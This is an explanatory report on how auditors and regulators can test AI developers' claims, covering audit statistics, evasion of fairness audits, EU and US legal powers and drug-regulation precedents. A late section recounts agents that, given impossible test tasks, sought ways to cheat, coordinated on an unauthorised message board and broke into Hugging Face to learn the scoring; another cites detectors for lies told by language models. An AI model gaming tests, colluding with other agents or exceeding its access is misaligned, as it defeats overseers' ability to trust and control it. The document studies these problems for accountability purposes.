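The stopping rule affects how often a useless safeguard appears to work. A useless safeguard has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly beneficial in a single test at the usual 5 percent level. If the developer tests after each of ten equal batches of data and stops as soon as the result is favourable, the chance rises to about 10 percent.

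A plan for analysing old records is weak evidence, because the developer may have tried many analyses before writing it. The auditor can avoid this problem by applying the plan to data from the next few months, or by using an outcome recorded in data the developer does not hold, such as hospital records. Otherwise, the auditor should write the plan. The developer can also give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset when the plan is filed. Any later change to the data would change the fingerprint, but a matching fingerprint does not show that the original entries were true.

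No plan can anticipate everything. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions a project whose researchers registered ten additional plans, totalling 368 pages, to study new outcomes. The developer can write rules in advance for some changes, such as a rule for which method to use if more than a tenth of the scores are missing. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019) finds that existing guidance for clinical trials implies fixed rules of this kind. For any other change, the developer should report the results of both the planned and the changed analysis and explain the change.

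### Multiverse analysis when it is too late to commit

If the developer has already analysed the data, the auditor can run every defensible combination of analysis choices and report all the results. Researchers call this a multiverse analysis. It shows whether the submitted result is typical and, if it isn't, which choice produced it.

In an invented example, the analyst has to choose whether to include people who left and whether to adjust for sleep. The table gives the estimated effect of heavy use on the rate of severe distress.

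| | Not adjusted for sleep | Adjusted for sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened an account | +5.0 points | +0.9 points |
| Current users only | −0.3 points | −0.8 points |

Only the +5.0 estimate matches the written claim, which covers people who later left and includes harm through lost sleep. The other three estimates are below a harm threshold of one percentage point, so a developer could say that its product passes most of the analyses. The auditor should use the results to find which choices matter, rather than count how many estimates fall below the threshold.

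Whoever draws up the list of analyses has a lot of influence over the conclusion. In the screen-time dispute described earlier, two teams reached different conclusions from the same surveys because they listed different analyses.

A long list of analyses can also hide the important disagreement. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) points out that if 240 of 250 analyses support a finding, an expert would need a long time to judge whether the other ten were reasonable. The auditor should therefore agree on a short list before seeing results. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly instructs an AI model to review a list of analytical choices without using the results and to merge those that are scientifically equivalent.

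A multiverse analysis cannot correct for a variable that nobody has data on. If money worries mask a harm but are missing from the dataset, they can distort every estimate in the table.

### Curated samples

Neither a plan nor a multiverse analysis ensures that the inputs are genuine. Most methods for checking inputs come from fairness audits, which compare how often a model approves people in two groups.

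A common American rule of thumb requires the lower approval rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher one. Suppose a model approves 30 percent of women and 60 percent of men, a ratio of 0.5. If the company submits real records of 1,000 women, 400 of them approved, and 1,000 men, 500 of them approved, the ratio in the sample is 0.8.

Lafargue and colleagues designed attacks that raise this ratio while changing the data as little as possible, then used seven statistical tests to compare the samples with the full datasets. On a bank-fraud dataset with a true ratio of 0.35, a sample a tenth the size of the dataset could reach a ratio of 1.0 and still pass every test. With a sample twice as large, the highest ratio that passed was 0.80. On a census dataset with a true ratio of 0.30, the corresponding ratios were 0.54 and 0.42, so the model would still have failed the audit.

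The bank-fraud data were easy to manipulate partly because only about 1 percent of the cases had the outcome of interest, so a few changes were enough. A developer could probably curate a sample about a rare harm just as easily. Larger samples make this harder. But the tests require access to the full dataset, and an authority with that access could calculate the ratio directly.

### Changing the model after the audit

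A company can also pass an audit with one model and release another. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the gap between two groups could grow if the released model only has to repeat its answers on the cases the auditor checked. The worst-case increase is at least

(N − B) / s,

where N is the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, B is the number of cases checked, and s is the size of the larger group.

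Suppose each group has 5,000 people and the audited model approves half of each. The company could widen the gap by approving the other 2,500 people in one group and rejecting the 2,500 approved in the other, so N is 5,000. Even if all 1,000 cases the auditor checks are among these, the company can change the other 4,000 and create a gap of 4,000 / 5,000, or 80 percentage points.

This assumes a model flexible enough to produce any output for any person, and the ordinary classifiers in the experiments by Verma and colleagues were less flexible. Checking more cases reduces the problem slowly. Regulators would do better to require the company to keep the audited version and let the auditor continue testing after release.

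### Hiding the auditor's questions

Companies can behave differently when they know what an auditor is looking at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements in Japan. Meta tracked the search terms regulators used in its public advertising library, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found.

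In an "oblivious audit", the company answers a large set of questions and locks in its answers cryptographically. The auditor then retrieves a random subset without revealing to the company which answers it reads. The subset also includes a few cases for which the auditor already knows the model's true answer.

Suppose a rule allows a gap of 25 percentage points between two groups, and the true gap is 26. In an ordinary audit with 200 people from each group, the company needs to falsify only two answers. If the auditor instead secretly draws the 400 cases from 2,000, the company would need 220 false answers for a 95 percent chance of passing under a formula from Godinot and colleagues, though a rough calculation suggests that about 80 would be enough. If the auditor already knows the true answers for five cases, and the company has an 80 percent chance of failing to recognise each one, the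 probability of catching the company rises from 2 percent in the ordinary audit to about 15 percent with the secret draw.

In the paper's examples with real datasets, the hidden audit often roughly doubled the chance of detection. That chance remained very low, even with 50 known answers, for a dataset in which the smaller group made up 8 percent of cases.

### Comparing two sources

If an auditor can query a company's model only through a channel the company controls, the company can connect that channel to a different model that follows the rules. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that the auditor cannot detect this from the channel alone, no matter how many queries it makes. They propose comparing the answers with a second source that the company cannot manipulate, such as what ordinary users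 see.

The sources need not match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they disagree when the company is honest. In one experiment, gender inferred from people's names was correct 94.2 percent of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches, while one that falsified a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. With 127 comparisons among 750 queries, the method detected manipulation 70 percent of the time.

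The auditor must estimate the normal error rate independently. If the company persuaded the auditor that names were wrong 15 percent of the time, 19 mismatches would look normal.

### How much access, data and computing power help

Goyal and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a detector would rate a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one. In the swapped-answer experiments described earlier, a detector that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, however many queries or how much computing power it used. Even a detector with access to the inner layers gained little from more than about 100 queries per model.

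They also tried to detect lies told by four large language models. Averaged across the four models, detectors scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and a view of one inner layer, slightly better than the 0.90 they scored with 3,000 transcripts and no such view. For one model, Mistral, however, more transcripts could make up for the missing view. With both the view and 3,000 transcripts, the average score was 0.98. But detectors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds, so a regulator should not rely on a lie detector just because it performed well in one test. These detectors also look for lies by a model, not by the company that runs it.

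### Variables the developer never supplied

| Check | Could it reveal a variable that was never supplied? |
|---|---|
| Tests for curated samples | Only if the full dataset includes it |
| Bounds on changes after an audit | No, they concern the model's answers |
| Oblivious audits | No, they make false answers harder to hide |
| Two-source audits | Only if the second source records it |
| Goyal and colleagues' detectors | No, and the experiments did not test whether logs or documentation would help |

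A developer that withholds a column can pass all these checks without lying, because its sample may be representative and its answers true. To discover the omission, the auditor needs evidence of what the company records, such as its data inventory, or an outside source with more columns. For example, service or resale records might have let NHTSA check Tesla's odometer readings and fill in some of the missing mileage.

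## What the law lets auditors demand

As of December 2026, few laws give a private auditor the right to receive a data inventory. Public authorities have stronger powers, especially in the European Union, and people who sue a developer can obtain a great deal of information through the courts. With most of these powers, outsiders can discover a variable they don't know about only if someone asks what the company records.

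### The EU's powers over AI developers

In the summer of 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the regulation also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act. With some exceptions, the office now supervises every AI system whose developer also built the underlying model, including most leading chatbots.

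The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can require a model's developer to supply its documentation and "any additional information" needed to check compliance. If the developer intentionally or negligently refuses or gives an incomplete answer, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

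A request under Article 91 has to specify what information the Commission wants, so a developer could answer a narrow question in full without disclosing a column the question did not mention. The Commission could avoid this by first asking for a list of all the columns and then asking about specific ones. Article 91 does not appear to rule this out if the list is necessary for checking compliance. Leaving a column off the list would then make the answer incomplete.

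The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data and question staff. They can also order the company to keep all the data they need, which would stop it from deleting a field once it knew of an investigation. The office can appoint outside auditors, so a private auditor could benefit from these powers by working for it. A company that resists faces daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is at most about €2.7 million a day.

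An inspector who can open the logs doesn't need to know a variable's name in advance. But the right of entry applies only inside the EU, and the people who know the data best may work in California. The office can inspect remotely, but it then depends more on the company to show it where to look.

The office can also request information without compelling an answer. It must then warn the company of fines for incorrect or misleading replies, while a compulsory request also warns of fines for incomplete ones. A later article allows fines for incomplete replies to "a request" of either kind, so it is not entirely clear whether a company can be fined for an incomplete reply to a voluntary request. The office would be safer using a compulsory request to guard against selective disclosure.

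A larger obstacle is that the office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which has no general ban on products that distress people. The office would have to link its request to a specific duty. It might cite the ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, or the duty of developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include risks to public health.

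*Article 92* also lets the Commission evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the evaluators' access may include source code, model weights and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. This is far more access than most outside evaluators get today, but it covers the model, not records about its users.

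In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves these new formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue can resolve misunderstandings quickly, but it again gives the developer more say over which data to present.

### Who decides whether an AI system caused an incident

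The AI Act also gives the developer's causal story a legal role. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider then investigates, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

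The deadlines prevent a provider from delaying its report until it has proof. But the Act defines a serious incident as one in which the system "directly or indirectly leads to" a harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. A provider that attributes a user's death entirely to an earlier illness could conclude that no serious incident had occurred and no deadline applied. The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a causal link, which leaves less room for that conclusion, but the provider still decides whether it suspects one.

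Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until then. Even after that, systems already on the market will stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, except for some that public authorities use. Companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the chatbot in the running example might never fall under Article 73.

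Its developer may still have to report incidents because the company makes one of the most capable models. Most such developers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how to report them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025), a report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and public databases, so they can't easily claim they didn't know about a case. But the company writes the root-cause analysis, so the AI Office should test it against the data like any other causal graph.

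### Audits and researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives private auditors a right to data from platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month. These companies must assess systemic risks, including serious effects on users' mental well-being, and pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor all relevant data, access to their premises and answers to its questions. A standalone chatbot falls under these rules only if the Commission designates it.

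"All relevant data" could include columns the auditor doesn't know exist. However, the platform chooses and pays the auditor, whose job is to decide whether the platform has met its legal duties. The auditor can do that by checking that a risk assessment exists and follows a sensible method, without estimating whether the product harms anyone.

Researchers can also request data. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. For publicly accessible data, researchers apply directly to the platform. For internal data, a national regulator vets the researchers, then sends the platform a request on their behalf. The second route opened on October 29, 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Delegated act on data access enters into force* (2025). In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly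 for failing to give researchers access to public data.

A platform may object that it does not have the data, or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. A complete inventory would show whether it has the data. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission’s Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* reported that the Commission's draft rules required each large platform to establish an inventory. But the inventories do not have to be exhaustive, so regulators and researchers have little opportunity to check an objection, as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out. An incomplete inventory also lets the platform decide which variables outsiders learn about.

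### State laws and federal information orders in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives auditors no right to data. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so some misleading causal claims would be illegal. But the ban covers only risks of, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger a mandatory report, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly.

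New York's similar RAISE Act is not yet in force. From January 1, 2027, large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee these developers.

A second California law, SB 243, is closer to the running case because it covers companion chatbots. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will be hard to interpret alone, since it could rise because users are more distressed, because the software detects distress better or because the product has more users.

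The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask much broader questions. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. Its questions included how they measure, test and monitor negative impacts before and after release. A company that answers this fully has to reveal which measures it keeps, including ones the FTC did not know about. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The fine for ignoring an order is only about $700 a day, though the agency can also ask a court to enforce the order.

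### Evidence from lawsuits

Plaintiffs can often obtain more information than regulators can. In an American federal lawsuit, each side can request any relevant material that is not legally privileged, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. The request can describe a category, such as all research on how a chatbot affects users' moods, so lawyers don't need to know that a particular study exists. They can also question a company representative under oath on topics they choose, such as what the company records about its users. California's courts, which are hearing many of the chatbot suits, have similar rules. The school districts suing Meta obtained the documents on Project Mercury through this process.

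Courts can also order a developer to hand over user data. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and in November to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. If a company destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavourable to the company. This is close to the rule proposed earlier for variables a developer refuses to supply.

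However, someone has to sue first, usually after the harm has happened. Courts also don't normally make a company collect data it never had, and much of what the parties exchange stays confidential.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and must publish a summary. The law does not require the auditor to ask why the rates differ, so the auditor has no legal reason to request data on qualifications, experience or other variables that would help explain a gap.

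Compliance has been poor, or at least hard to observe. A 2024 study of 391 employers by Lucas Wright and colleagues found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

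### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require companies to provide any information it needs for its online safety work. It can also require them to generate information they do not already hold, which could help when nobody has recorded a variable. But the Act was written for search engines and services where users share content, and as passed it did not cover every chatbot.

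| Power | Who can use it | Maximum penalty | Can it reach an unknown variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, information about models | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, if it asks for an inventory |
| AI Act, inspections of supervised systems | AI Office and auditors it appoints | The same, plus daily penalties | Yes, inspectors can search the records |
| Digital Services Act, yearly audit | Auditor the platform hires | 6% of turnover | Yes, if the auditor looks for it |
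| Digital Services Act, research access | Vetted researchers, through a regulator | 6% of turnover | Not reliably, because inventories can be incomplete |
| SB 53 | California receives reports | $1 million per violation | No |
| FTC information orders | FTC | About $700 a day, and a court order | Yes, if it asks what the company measures |
| Court discovery | Parties to a lawsuit | Court sanctions | Yes, through requests by category |
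| New York City hiring law | Auditor the employer hires | $1,500 per violation | No |
| Online Safety Act | Ofcom | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million | Yes, for services the Act covers |

### Voluntary access after the Hugging Face breach

Where the law gives outsiders no right of access, they need the developer's invitation. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

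Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones METR had already proposed. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators found that it had. The test, ExploitGym, requires agents to break into programs through a particular flaw, and its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored.

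But the agreement excluded the question of how this behaviour had arisen in training. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigators could not pursue this. They could examine whether the design of the test caused the behaviour, but not whether training did, so outsiders have independent evidence about only the first. Both may have contributed, and there is no evidence that OpenAI chose the scope to hide anything.

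OpenAI also set the dates, June 26 to July 13. It has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some transcripts they already had. To check for missing agents, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor could check for missing records this way, but the check could not show how the agents on the board differed from the many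 that never found it, because the dataset did not include them.

OpenAI was cooperative in other respects. It extended the visit from two days to six, made nine researchers available and shared the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. OpenAI used its right to redact some context about how that model was trained, but the investigators could say publicly whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions.

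According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks future investigations should go deeper, with outsiders able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and interview staff. This could take weeks or months, and a developer can currently decline.

### What drug regulators can demand

Drug regulation goes much further. Before an American company can sell a new drug, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Its application must include data on individual patients in the main trials, and full case records for those who died or dropped out because of an adverse event. The company must also submit any other information relevant to safety that it has obtained from any source, so it has to disclose a variable that bears on safety even if the FDA doesn't know the variable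 exists.

Drug companies must publicly register most trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Once a drug is approved, they have 15 days to report serious and unexpected adverse events, whether or not they think the drug was responsible. This reporting rule avoids the main weakness of Article 73, since a company can't get out of it by blaming another cause.

The benefit of submitting everything is clearest with antidepressants. Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials that companies had registered with the FDA to what medical journals later published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published as negative. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's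 figure was 51 percent. The published trials also overstated the drugs' effect by about a third.

The FDA knew about the failures because companies had to tell it about each trial before starting. AI developers have no such duty for their experiments. But the FDA requirement protected only the regulator, and doctors and patients relied on the distorted record for years. Public registration was meant to fix this, though many companies still report late, as the figures from Dai and colleagues showed.

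### Vioxx and the heart-protection story

The case of the painkiller Vioxx shows that a regulator can have the data and still act too slowly. In 2000, Merck published a trial comparing Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Twenty people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. Merck said that Vioxx was harmless to the heart and that naproxen protected it. Two causal stories could therefore explain the gap:

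- Merck's story: naproxen → fewer heart attacks
- the rival story: Vioxx → more heart attacks

The trial's results could not distinguish between the two explanations because it had no placebo group. Confounding was not the problem, since participants were randomly assigned to the drugs.

An auditor could still have asked how large a protective effect Merck's explanation required. Because the groups were almost equal in size, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks. Aspirin, a well-established treatment, had prevented 44 percent in a large trial of American doctors. In 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled studies of naproxen and estimated that it lowered the risk by about 14 percent. If so, the naproxen group would have had about 4.7 heart attacks without the drug, and Vioxx would still have more than quadrupled the risk.

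The journal article reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. Merck said the other three came after the cut-off date for heart problems. The journal's editors later criticised the article because that date was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems, where Vioxx did better.

The FDA had all 20 cases by early 2001. That September, it warned Merck that the naproxen explanation was hypothetical and that Vioxx itself might be causing the heart attacks. But the drug was already on sale, so the burden of proof had in effect moved to the regulator. At the time, the FDA could not order a new trial or impose a new warning label, and the label did not change until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among people taking it.

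Merck had other evidence from two placebo-controlled trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, consultants for people suing the company, examined internal documents on the trials. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis counted 34 deaths among patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among those assigned to placebo. The report it sent the FDA in July counted mainly deaths during treatment, 29 on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. This lowered the ratio of death rates from about 2.9 to 1.7. Merck denied misleading the agency. How a company counts people who leave a trial can greatly affect the result, even when a regulator has extensive rights to data.

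In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require new trials of drugs already on sale and to order safety warnings. An AI regulator would need a similar power for variables that a developer never recorded, such as money worries, because the right to see existing data doesn't cover them.

Copying the whole system would be impractical. A drug's formula stays the same for years, while a chatbot may change every few weeks, and requiring a trial before each update would stop most updates. A regulator could keep the full requirements for claims where an error would be serious, such as that a companion chatbot is safe for children. The duties to register experiments and to report serious events without first judging the cause would be much less burdensome and could apply more widely.

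### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Developers have legitimate reasons to resist disclosure. Goyal and colleagues point out that query access alone may let someone extract some of a model's training data or train a rival model on its answers. A list of variables could also reveal a company's plans. But these arguments are much stronger for model weights than for records of users' sleep, and companies can overstate them, as Tesla did with its mileage data.

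One solution is to let a few named people see everything. When the European Commission accuses a developer of breaking the AI Act, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full file, including other companies' secrets. They may not share those secrets with their client, and the Commission can require them to read the documents at its offices. In an audit, named experts could likewise see all the data but publish only their conclusions. The Commission also checks whether its own experts have had contracts with the developer in the past year.

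Privacy is a harder problem, and the best protection is to send the auditor's code to the data. In OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on health records, researchers write their code using made-up data. The system then runs the code on the real records and returns only summary results that staff have checked. It also keeps a public log of the code, which makes selective reporting harder. For an AI audit, a system like this should be run by the regulator or another independent body, not by the developer.

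Secure systems of this kind usually hide small counts to prevent readers from identifying individuals. When harms are rare, those counts may be the most important evidence. A rule that hid counts below five would have removed the four heart attacks in the naproxen group. The auditor and the regulator should therefore see the exact figures, even if the public does not.

Security is a reason to limit publication, since details of a cyberattack or a dangerous biological experiment could help someone repeat it. It is a weaker reason to withhold the details from a regulator with secure facilities. SB 53 usefully requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years.

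A serious drawback of confidential review is that fewer people can find mistakes. NHTSA's error over Autosteer, for example, went uncorrected until the agency released Tesla's data. When data must stay secret, the regulator should have a second team analyse them under the same restrictions, without seeing the first team's result.
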